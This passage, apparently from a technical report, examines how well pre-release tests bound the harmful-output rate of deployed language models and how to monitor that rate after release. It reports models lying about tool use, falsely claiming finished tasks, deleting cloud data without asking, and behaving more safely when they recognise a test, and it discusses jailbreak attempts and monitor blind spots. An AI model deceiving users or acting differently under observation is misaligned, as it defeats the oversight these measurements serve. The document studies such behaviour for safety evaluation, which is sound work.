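| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 215 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 21 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 32 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 44 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 141 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 15 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
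| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 35.2 |

The method worked best for lying about tools. The rate tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. The method did worst on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

The measured rate for GPT-5.4 was above the bound in nine of the 20 categories. Sampling error alone should cause this in about one. Two of the nine rates were only about 6% above their bounds, which could be chance, since the measured rates also come from a sample. The other seven were too far above their bounds for chance to explain.

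A larger simulation would not have helped. The forecast for fabricated facts is based on about 250 cases, which gives it a standard error of around 6%, yet the true rate was two and a half times as high. Ten times as many replies would have moved the bound closer to the forecast of 127 and further from the true rate of 322. Multiplying all 20 bounds by 2.3 would have been enough to cover the true rate in every category except calculator hacking, which needed a factor of 9, but nobody could have known those factors in advance.

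Williams and colleagues tabulate 38 of their 60 forecasts. Ten of the 38 were off by more than a factor of two, and all ten were too low, which is also worrying for anyone who wants to certify a model.

### Changed users or an unfaithful test?

A forecast can fail because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own deployment. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

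forecast / real rate = (replay of GPT-5.2 conversations / replay of GPT-5.4 conversations) × (replay of GPT-5.4 conversations / real rate).

The model and the simulation are the same in both replays, so the first factor measures only the change in conversations, which is the covariate shift of the earlier sections. The second factor compares simulated and real replies on the same mix of conversations, so it measures only how faithful the simulation is. The two can partly or fully cancel. If a change in users halves the forecast relative to the true rate and the simulation doubles it, the forecast matches the deployment rate despite both errors.

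The change in users mattered less than the researchers had expected. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the simulation must account for at least a factor of eight in that case. Williams and colleagues suspect this was mainly because they generated the simulated replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT, a difference they say they have since removed. Tools are also hard to simulate, because a web search made during the simulation may return different results from those the user would have received.

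For this release, then, the methods for correcting covariate shift would have fixed the smaller part of the problem.

A factor of 2.5 is also much smaller than in the running example, where the deployment rate can be up to 21 times the test bound. That is encouraging, but it describes one step between two similar models in the same product. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness when a new model gains abilities or tools, because users may then do things that the old conversations don't contain.

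### Rates that move while the model stays the same

The rate also varies within a deployment. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within the earlier deployments and found that, for the median category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed between one model and the next. A new model made more difference than the passage of time only among the categories with the largest variation.

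OpenAI changed the system prompt and other settings while the models were in use, which may explain some of this movement. The rest presumably reflects changes in what people ask. The rate can rise above a bound calculated from an earlier month's conversations even without a new model.

The researchers took their conversations from the whole of each earlier deployment, hoping to even out seasonal effects. They now think the most recent conversations would have been a better choice. Using only recent conversations reduces the shift between the sample and the coming deployment, but it leaves fewer conversations to draw on, which increases the sampling error.

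### A tolerance limit for the forecasts themselves

One could try to allow for these misses with Wilks's method, scoring each forecast by dividing the real rate by the forecast rate. A score of 3 means the real rate was three times the forecast. Using the highest score as a 95/95 limit requires at least 59 scores, and the study has 60.

The highest known score is 21, for calculator hacking. The likelihood ratio in the running example is also about 21, by coincidence. If none of the scores missing from the paper's tables is higher, one could claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of forecasts are too low by a factor of at most 21. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 would then have a limit of 210 per 100,000. This limit is loose, and up to one category in 20 could still exceed it.

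Even this claim fails, though, because it requires the past and future scores to be exchangeable. That means that every order in which they might occur is equally likely, so the next score is no more likely to be the highest than any of the previous 60. There are several reasons to doubt this:

- The scores come in groups. All 20 forecasts for a release share the same old conversations, the same simulation software and the same new model, so one fault can spoil many of them together.
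- The same 20 categories appear three times, and a behavior that depends on web searches will be hard to simulate every time.
- The forecasts for rare behaviors rest on a handful of cases and scatter more widely than those for common ones.
- OpenAI keeps changing both the simulation and the models. Fixing the software may make future errors smaller, and giving models new tools may make them larger.

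The grouping alone could remove most of the confidence. In the extreme case, where a score depends entirely on the release, the study has three independent scores instead of 60. The highest of three would be a limit for at least 95% of future releases with only 14% confidence. At 95% confidence, it would be a limit for only 37% of them. The effective number of independent scores is somewhere between three and 60, and it can't be determined from the data. Reaching 95% confidence for 95% of releases would take 59 independent scores. At the pace of the GPT-5 series, collecting 59 releases would take more than ten years, and the first would then be weak evidence about the last.

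Past errors are still a useful warning. A developer whose earlier forecasts were sometimes two or three times too low should not release a model just because its bound is 10% below the acceptable rate.

### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside evaluators can't replay ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

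Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave less often in a category, the WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also can't read a model's private reasoning, which the judge needs for categories such as fabricated facts. Hiding that reasoning from the judge raised the average error in the misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

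Sheahan and Carroll's post on WildChat adds GPT-5 and the older model o3 and uses 19 categories, so its averages differ from the paper's. Over these five models, the correlation between forecasts and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That 95% describes errors already seen and has no confidence level. Five models and 19 categories give up to 95 errors, so a 95/95 limit would be the second-largest error, again only if the errors were exchangeable.

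Sheahan and Carroll report far larger errors, about 37-fold, for six categories they link to agentic work, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. A few extreme misses probably account for much of the 37-fold figure, since they report an average error of only 3.6 for all misalignment categories together. WildChat is of little use here because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello.

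In one exception to this pattern, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the rate seen in deployment, even though the models in the original conversations never did it. Old conversations can reveal a new fault if people still ask the kind of question that triggers it.

### Agents and other developers

Replaying is harder for agents, because an agent's next step depends on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools. For a test with about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some network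 services.

To measure realism, they showed a judge a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about what guessing would give. When they replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehavior were close to the real ones. This tests how faithful the simulation is, but it doesn't test a forecast for a new model.

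OpenAI already publishes such forecasts at release. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.056% of the model's replies in ChatGPT might break the company's rules on harassment, before any other safeguards act. It also acknowledges "sometimes significant biases" in these estimates, since replaying GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 didn't reproduce its real rates.

For a newer model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks by employees. A monitor flagged 34 of them (0.063%) for serious misbehavior that a user would probably object to strongly, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged none at the highest level, reserved for actions in a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, the 95% upper bounds on these two rates are about 0.083% and 0.0055%. But the judge recognized the simulated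 continuations more often than in the GPT-5.4 test, picking them as real 42.6% of the time. The card also appeared at release, too early to include deployment outcomes.

Each of these tests also examines only the model's final turn. OpenAI reports elsewhere that it paused internal deployment of a model built for long tasks after several incidents. It says evaluations are most useful when they match real tasks in kind and length.

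There seems to be no comparable study from another developer, and outsiders lack the data to do one. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, a testing tool made by Anthropic, the two methods ranked the models almost identically. But both methods are tests, and without the other companies' logs, no one can tell whether either matches what users see. The researchers also say that their judge may favor OpenAI's models.

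*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) suggests an easier step for outsiders, weighting a benchmark's failure rate in each category by how common that category is in real use. At a 1% failure rate, a category that makes up 1 in 100,000 conversations produces one harmful reply per ten million conversations, while a category that makes up 1 in 100 produces one per ten thousand. Benchmark prompts may still differ from what people write about the same topic, and the only way to measure that difference is to compare the forecast with the logs after release.

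## Do the bounds hold against users who search for failures and models that recognise tests?

The bounds so far assume that users don't deliberately choose inputs that produce harmful outputs, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in other conversations. Users who search for failures break the first assumption, and models that recognise tests may break the second.

### When users look for the worst input

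In the running example, one group's share of the inputs grew from 0.05% to 1.05% for reasons unrelated to the model's weaknesses. But a user who wants a harmful answer keeps trying inputs until one works and then uses that one, so the deployment distribution Q depends on the model. If the developer fixes one weakness, these users move on to another. Logs from the previous model therefore reflect that model's weaknesses and can give the wrong weights for the new one.

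The bound of 0.01% from 30,000 harmless outputs limits the average probability of harm over all inputs, not the probability for any single input. One input in 20,000 could produce a harmful output every time, and the average would still be 0.005%. Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory to estimate the worst of many random queries, but users who search for failures don't pick queries at random.

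If users who search for failures are rare, the average harmful-output rate over all traffic can stay low. If they send at most 0.1% of the inputs and everyone else's inputs follow the test distribution, the total-variation bound on the overall rate is 0.11%. That may be low enough for insults, but a single success may matter more than the average when the harm is help with a weapon.

### Repeated attempts

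If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

At a rate of 0.01% per attempt, a user has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 30,000, which is as many as the test contained.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, warn that this formula may not hold for users who adapt, or for requests that differ in difficulty. If 1% of requests get a harmful answer 1% of the time and the rest never do, the average is again 0.01%. A user who picks one request at random and repeats it 10,000 times now has about a 1% chance of success, but a user who knows which requests are vulnerable needs 300 attempts for a 95% chance.

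The average success rate can therefore stay the same while the risk from repeated attempts changes. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmful requests to two old Llama 2 models and drew 49 answers to each request at each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. With an average success rate of 20%, that share could in principle be anywhere from 20% to nearly 100%.

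Nguyen and colleagues gave a Llama 2 model 50 harmful requests with their wording unchanged. None succeeded in the main benchmark, but when they drew 100 answers to each request, the judge model, Qwen3-30B, counted 50% of the requests as successful. A 0.7% chance of each answer being counted as harmful would be enough to explain both results. The answers counted as harmful could be real harm or false alarms, since judging 100 answers per request also gives the judge 100 opportunities to make a mistake. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

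Developers can report both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both for an automated search. Attempts rarely succeeded in any area. At least one attempt succeeded in fewer than half of the scenarios for biological and chemical harm, but in most scenarios for the other areas, including cyberattacks and influence operations.

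### What a red team can certify

Testers can still bound the success rate of a defined population of attackers with a defined amount of effort. Chouldechova and colleagues borrow the idea of a threat model from computer security and define it by a distribution of harmful goals, a criterion for success, and conditions such as the attacker's resources and information. An attack success rate then estimates a probability under that threat model. If the trials are independent, the Clopper–Pearson method applies to this rate as it does to a harmful-output rate.

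It is safest to count each tester's whole effort as one trial, because one person's attempts, like repeated answers to one prompt, aren't independent. Suppose a developer draws 300 testers at random from a pool of security professionals, gives each a random goal and 40 hours, and nobody succeeds. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of such efforts would succeed. If the testers share discoveries, their efforts aren't independent.

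The 1% bound applies to 40 hours of searching and doesn't carry over to longer searches. If the chance of success were the same in every 40-hour period, a user's chance of succeeding at least once in 400 hours could be as high as 9.6%, and it could be higher still because people learn as they search. Having more attackers also raises the chance that at least one succeeds. To be 95% confident that this chance is at most 5% among 10,000 users who each search for 40 hours, the developer would need about 584,000 testers, none of whom succeeded. Once one user publishes a working input, the others no longer have to search, which changes the conditions of the threat model.

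The bound also depends on which requests are tested and on what counts as one trial. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities from a published set of supposedly harmful requests. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that answering two clearly would not, and that the other seven were borderline. They also criticize a comparison of two attacks with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack's result was chosen from 392 answers per request, while the second's came from a single answer. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

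A red team is often a handful of experts who follow their hunches. This is a good way to find failures, and Chouldechova and colleagues describe such work as a kind of "existence proof", since one successful attack shows that a failure exists. If the experts find nothing, the developer learns that they did not succeed with the time and tools they had. That is more reassuring the better the experts are, but the result has no confidence level because they aren't a random sample of attackers.

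### When the model can tell a test from real use

A model that recognises tests may respond differently to two inputs that look the same to the evaluator. Suppose every test input combines a request with a cue that reveals the test, such as the layout of an exam question, while users send the same mix of requests without the cue. An evaluator who compares only the requests will give every input a likelihood ratio of 1. Reweighting with these ratios assumes that the model responds to a request in the same way with or without the cue. If the evaluator counts the cue as part of the input, the deployment inputs have probability zero under the test distribution, so no weights can correct for the difference.

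Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 recognizes tests. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from real traffic or an evaluation. They also used monitors to search the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about the oversight process.

| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning states awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
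|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The detector relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in real traffic mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

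The first column shows what the model can do when asked to look for a test. A model busy with a task may never look for one, and a model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on six open models. At the best layer of each model, the probe ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one over 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no stated awareness of a test, and the probe's score barely correlated with what the model stated.

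These probes may be detecting the layout of prompts. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* finds that they respond overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks and don't carry over to free-form prompts. Heidari and colleagues took their test prompts from standard benchmarks and their real prompts from WildChat, so the objection could apply to their work. But whether the model recognises the test makes little difference to a bound, because the test result is just as misleading if the layout alone makes the model safer.

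### What recognition could do to the bound

The possible damage is easy to calculate. Suppose the model recognizes a share a of the test inputs, and its chance of harm on those is φ times what it would be in deployment. Assume also that the requests are otherwise the same and that recognition doesn't depend on how risky a request is. If r is the deployment rate, a test of n outputs finds no harm with a probability of about exp(−n r (1 − a + aφ)). Setting this to 5% gives

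r ≤ 3 / ( n × (1 − a + aφ) ).

For 30,000 harmless outputs, the bounds are:

| Harm on recognized inputs, relative to deployment (φ) | Bound if the model recognizes 99% of the test | Bound if it recognizes 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The same (1) | 0.010% | 0.010% |
| 40% lower (0.6) | 0.017% | 0.010% |
| 90% lower (0.1) | 0.092% | 0.010% |
| None (0) | 1.0% | 0.011% |

In the worst case, only the 300 outputs the model produced when it took the input for real use are informative. If the model recognises every input as a test and produces no harmful outputs on them, the test gives no bound. The tester can't estimate φ from a test with no harmful outputs, so it has to come from other experiments.

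### How much does behavior change?

Experiments so far differ on the size of the effect and even its direction. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that Sheshadri and colleagues found a "compliance gap" above 1% in only five of 25 models. In this research, the gap is the difference between how often a model complies when it believes its answers are being observed and how often it complies when it does not.

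Other researchers vary the stated purpose of a request. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 35 open models on harmful requests and found 21 significant effects among 140. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by up to 30 percentage points. Calling it real lowered compliance by 5 to 6 points, and so did saying that somebody would grade the answer. If models simply behaved better in tests, "real" and "graded" should have had opposite effects.

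Whether the bounds hold may depend on what the model thinks is being tested. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the model Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. A safety test that the model mistakes for a test of following instructions could therefore overstate the harmful-output rate.

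*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, includes a similar example. One model suspected that it was in a simulated test where the right answer might be to refuse, but decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. That ratio of about 0.6 would raise the bound only to 0.017%. But the model may have suspected a test more often when the hazard was most blatant, and it might have handled those hazards more safely anyway. The benchmark's researchers see no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes.

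To get around that problem, researchers alter the model's internal activity to change its recognition of tests. In a system card that Ivanov quotes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Anthropic reports that suppressing one internal signal of being in a test moderately increased a Claude model's misaligned behavior. The new rate was above the normal rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but below that of Sonnet 4.5. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* intervened in the same way on several open models and found significant effects on safety that differed in size and direction.

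Such interventions may change more than recognition. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified the neurons most closely associated with statements about being tested and held 5,000 of them at their usual level for other text. Stated awareness, which had ranged from 12.6% to 51.8% across models and benchmarks, fell to at most 1.4%. In the model QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, even in answers that would not have mentioned a test. The loss of the statements explained only 4–10% of that fall. About half occurred because the same neurons contribute directly to refusal, so the total fall overstates the effect of evaluation awareness.

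All of these studies also measure behavior common enough to count. Nobody has shown that the same ratios hold for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 outputs. A ratio measured on one model also may not hold for the next version. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, compare two open models that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, and find that stated awareness of being tested roughly doubled between them.

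*Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, withheld a verdict on the alignment of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. The model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments.

### Realistic tests and their limit

One remedy is to make tests look like real use, which deployment simulation does well for chat. The detector classified 5.12% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones as tests, so recognition should have little effect on a bound from such a test. However, this result comes from GPT-5.2 replaying its own conversations, and a more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

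Tests that evaluators write themselves are harder to disguise. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that in scenarios for agents, a model's awareness of being tested depends on whether the task is plausible, not on how realistic the setting is. Adding convincing emails and file names may not help if no employer would assign the task.

Even a perfect replay of past conversations contains only conditions that occurred in them. A model that misbehaves only when a conversation mentions an event from after its release, or only when it has a payment tool that earlier models lacked, would pass a replay of any size, whether or not it could recognize a test. The bound has to allow for harm in every conversation that involves the new tool, just as it does for a language that the test left out.

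Williams and colleagues suggest finding rare failures by oversampling the conversations most likely to produce them, then correcting for the oversampling. They note that this won't work if the old conversations don't trigger the new behavior. A developer can test the new tool before release, but since nobody has used it yet, the tests have to rely on invented requests. These aren't a random sample of future use, and the model may recognize them as tests.

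## How can one tell after release that the bound no longer holds?

After release, a developer can measure the harmful-output rate in deployment directly. Suppose the developer draws 30,000 outputs at random from the first month's traffic and the judge finds no harm in them. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.01% on that month's rate, with 95% confidence. The outputs come from the deployment distribution Q, so the developer doesn't have to assume anything about how Q differs from the test distribution. New languages, new tools and any change in behavior outside tests appear in the sample in proportion to their share of traffic.

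This kind of sampling would quickly expose the problem in the running example. If the model responds harmfully to 10% of the group's inputs, the deployment rate is 0.105%, and a random sample of about 2,850 outputs has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful output.

The bound covers only the month and the traffic the developer sampled, and it still needs a correction for the judge's errors. Williams and colleagues found that rates vary from week to week even when the model stays the same, so the developer has to keep sampling.

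### Why a daily check gives false alarms

Suppose the deployment rate is exactly the certified 0.01%, and the developer labels 10,000 outputs a day and raises an alarm whenever the 95% lower bound on that day's rate is above 0.01%. On average, one labeled output a day will be harmful, and four in a day will trigger an alarm. The chance of a false alarm is 1.9% on any one day, 44% within 30 days and 99.9% within a year. Pooling all the labels since release makes this chance grow more slowly, but a false alarm is still certain eventually.

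A rolling z-test compares the average of recent scores with a baseline after every new score. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes this as standard industry practice. On two datasets, Li found that the test raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

The developer could divide the 5% error among the days. If the allowance on day i is proportional to 1/i², the total stays at 5% forever, but by day 30 the allowance is only 0.0034%. In simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, found that bounds corrected in this way were looser than those from a confidence sequence. This is a series of bounds L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, for which

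Pr[ L_t > r for any t ] ≤ 5%.

The chance that any bound in the whole series is too high is at most 5%, so the developer can look after every output.

### Betting against the certified rate

One way to build such a sequence is to bet against the certified rate with imaginary money. To monitor a certified rate of 0.01%, the developer proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Draw an output at random from current traffic and have it labeled, with J = 1 for harmful and J = 0 for harmless.
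3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(J − 0.0001), where λ is the size of the bet.
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth has reached 20. Otherwise return to step 2.

With λ = 1, a harmless output multiplies the wealth by 0.9999 and a harmful one multiplies it by almost 2. If the true rate is 0.01%, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is lower, the bettor loses on average. In either case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

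If the true rate has doubled to 0.02%, every 10,000 outputs contain two harmful ones on average. Together these multiply the wealth by about 4, while the harmless outputs multiply it by about 0.37. The logarithm of the wealth therefore grows by about 0.39 on average per 10,000 outputs, and it has to reach ln 20, which is about 3.0. The wealth usually overshoots 20, and with that included, the alarm comes after about 84,000 labeled outputs on average, about 17 of them harmful. In roughly one case in ten, it takes more than twice as many outputs.

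A larger increase takes far fewer outputs to detect. At the running example's rate of 0.105%, the same bet raises an alarm after about 5,200 outputs. Setting λ = 9, so that each harmful output multiplies the wealth by 10, reduces this to about 2,600, but that bet would usually never detect a doubled rate. The developer can split the starting wealth equally between the two bets and track the total. Detecting a doubled rate then takes at most about 102,000 outputs on average, and detecting the rate of 0.105% takes at most about 3,000. The size of the bet may also change over time, provided it depends only on earlier labels.

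The developer gets a confidence sequence by running a separate bet against every possible rate. The lower bound at any moment is the lowest rate whose bet has not yet reached 20.

A doubled rate usually goes undetected for tens of thousands of outputs, so the absence of an alarm does not show that the rate is still below 0.01%. To renew the certificate, the developer has to bet in the other direction, that the rate is below 0.01%, as in the sequential test for early stopping before release.

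### Comparing deployment with the test

Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced this approach for deployed models in a form that compares two samples. They compute an upper confidence bound U on the model's error rate from the test, and update a lower confidence sequence L_t as labels arrive from deployment. They raise an alarm when

L_t > U + ε,

where ε is the increase that the developer is willing to tolerate. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the two bounds. A developer can also replace U + ε with a fixed limit, as in the bet above.

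For rare harms, the fixed limit is simpler. Suppose the true rate in the test was 0.001% and none of the 30,000 test outputs was harmful. With half of the 5% error assigned to each bound, the upper bound U is 0.0123%. The comparison can't detect even a tenfold increase in the true rate, to 0.01%, because the new rate is still below U.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their method on much higher error rates. In an experiment with handwritten digits, they distorted the images in several ways and looked for a rise of 10 percentage points in the error rate. Only shifting the digits consistently triggered the alarm, although people would probably find those images the easiest to read. In another experiment, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog consistently triggered it.

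### When the rate rises after a long safe period

A simple bet reacts slowly after a long run of harmless outputs. After 100,000 of them, the wealth has fallen to about 0.00005. If the rate then doubles, the wealth takes about 343,000 more outputs on average to reach 20, instead of 84,000.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy, which is to keep starting new tests and raise an alarm when any of them crosses its threshold. Suppose the developer starts a new bet every day and raises the threshold from 20 to 365. If the rate never rises, the average time to a false alarm is at least 365 days. If the rate doubles, the bet started that day reaches its threshold after about 160,000 outputs on average, however long the safe period was. The 5% limit on ever raising a false alarm no longer applies, because a monitor that keeps starting new bets will eventually raise one. *Sequential change detection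 via backward confidence sequences* (2023) has the same aim and shows that the expected delay is shorter when the rise in risk is larger.

Monitoring the average error rate since release also causes delay. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, gave a small question-answering model harder questions from step 200 onward. The average error rate since the start exceeded the limit at step 280, but an alarm based on one true label per step came only at about step 530. Their method added 15 machine labels per step, used the true labels to correct the bias in the machine labels, and raised the alarm at about step 500.

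The saving of 30 steps is small, and the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm by default. The best machine labeler, GPT-4.1, reduced the average time to about 450 steps. The correction is also weak for rare harms, because only the true labels can reveal what the labeler misses. A kind of harm that the labeler never recognizes shows up no sooner than it would in a small random sample.

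### A change in inputs is not a rise in harm

Monitoring only the inputs takes much less work, because nobody has to label outputs. In the running example, the developer could bet that the group has grown, multiplying the wealth by 21 for each input from the group and by 0.99 for every other input. This bet would raise an alarm after about 200 inputs, whereas a bet on harm would need thousands of labeled outputs.

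But the developer has to know which group to watch, and the alarm would go off even if the model answered all of the group's questions safely. The harmful-output rate can also rise when the inputs haven't changed, for example when the developer changes the system prompt.

General tests for a change in the data have similar problems. Podkopaev and Ramdas examined tests that look for any change in the distribution, using scores that reflect the model's errors. The tests behaved similarly under a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one. They also failed to detect a harmful shift that had been present since the first deployment input, because nothing changed after that.

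*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats data shifts and performance losses as separate things to test for. A change in inputs is a good reason to label more outputs, and a rise in harm may be a reason to restrict or withdraw the model.

### Auditing the model with the same prompts

A test can also hold the prompts fixed and look for changes in the model. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send each prompt to both the certified model and the current one, and score both answers from 0 to 1 for a behavior such as toxicity. If the scores are b and b′, they multiply the wealth by

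(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).

Here φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier answers which scores distinguish the two models. The tolerance ε is how far the distributions of scores may differ before the change counts. The distance between them is the largest difference in the average of φ that a network of this kind can produce.

To test the audit with zero tolerance, the researchers removed the safety training from three small open models and saved ten altered versions of each. With at most 2,000 prompts, the audit detected even the versions of Llama 3 8B closest to the original almost 80% of the time. The false-positive rate stayed below 5% when they compared each original model with itself.

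The audit then compared Llama 3 8B with five versions trained further on unrelated tasks, which had made the answers more toxic. The tolerance was 0.0038, the distance caused by changing only the sampling settings. With 4,000 prompts per test, the audit flagged all five versions every time. At higher tolerances it flagged fewer. For one version, 3 of 24 tests raised an alarm even though the tolerance exceeded the estimated distance. That is more than 5%, but chance could explain it.

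A tolerance of 0.0038 is far too loose for rare harms. If the scores are harm labels, the distance is at most the difference between the two harmful-output rates, so the rate could rise from 0.01% to 0.39% without exceeding the tolerance. Even with zero tolerance, a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% would be hard to detect with 4,000 prompts, because they would produce fewer than one harmful output on average at either rate.

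The audit also detects improvements. In a separate translation experiment, it nearly always detected the switch to a better model after only 100 samples. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, also test for any change in the meaning of a model's answers, but their test fixes the sample size in advance, so it isn't suitable for repeated checks. Richter and colleagues warn that their audit can miss isolated changes such as backdoors, which affect the model only when a particular trigger appears.

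### Saving labels by sampling flagged outputs more often

A developer can reduce the number of labels needed by running a lightweight filter on all traffic and labeling a larger share of the outputs it flags. Suppose the filter flags 1% of outputs, and these contain 80% of the harmful ones. If more than 1% of flagged outputs are harmful, the overall rate must be above 0.01%, even if every other output is harmless. When the overall rate doubles from 0.01% to 0.02%, the harmful share of flagged outputs rises from 0.8% to 1.6%. A bet against a share of 1% then raises an alarm after about 2,000 labels on average, compared with 84,000 without the filter.

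To estimate the overall rate, the developer has to weight each harmful output by the inverse of its chance of being labeled. Suppose a million outputs include 200 harmful ones, with 160 among the 10,000 flagged outputs and 40 among the rest. The developer labels 1 in 10 flagged outputs and 1 in 1,000 of the others, or about 2,000 in total. The flagged sample contains about 16 harmful outputs, which count as 160. There is a 96% chance that the other sample contains none, which makes the estimate about 160. If it contains one, that output counts as 1,000 and the estimate is about 1,160.

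The estimate is right on average but doesn't provide a useful upper bound, because the sample has only about 990 unflagged outputs. Even if all of them are harmless, up to 0.3% of unflagged outputs could be harmful. If the filter misses the new kind of harm, the bet on flagged outputs won't detect it. Oversampling therefore triggers some alarms sooner, but renewing the certificate still requires a large sample of unflagged outputs.

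Li found a related problem when a cheap judge decided which outputs an expensive judge should check. One such rule detected the decline in quality, but at 87–89% of the cost of checking everything. Another failed to respond when the cheap judge was too generous. Li instead raises the sampling rate as the bet's wealth grows, which costs 21–28% of full checking but detects declines more slowly. Li also found that separate monitors for each topic detected a mild decline within one topic, while a monitor that pooled all topics never did.

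### When the judge changes

An alarm can also come from a change in the judge, especially if the judge is a commercial model that its provider updates without notice. Li sets aside 200 items with human labels and has the current judge rescore one after every five new outputs. A separate bet raises an alarm if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes. New users and a new product can't affect these items, so only a change in the judge can change the gap.

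In Li's main experiment, the method detected a real update from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs, and on a second dataset it did so in 50 of 60. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the method attributed the change correctly in 110 of 120 runs on the main dataset. The scores measured answer quality, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work for rare harms.

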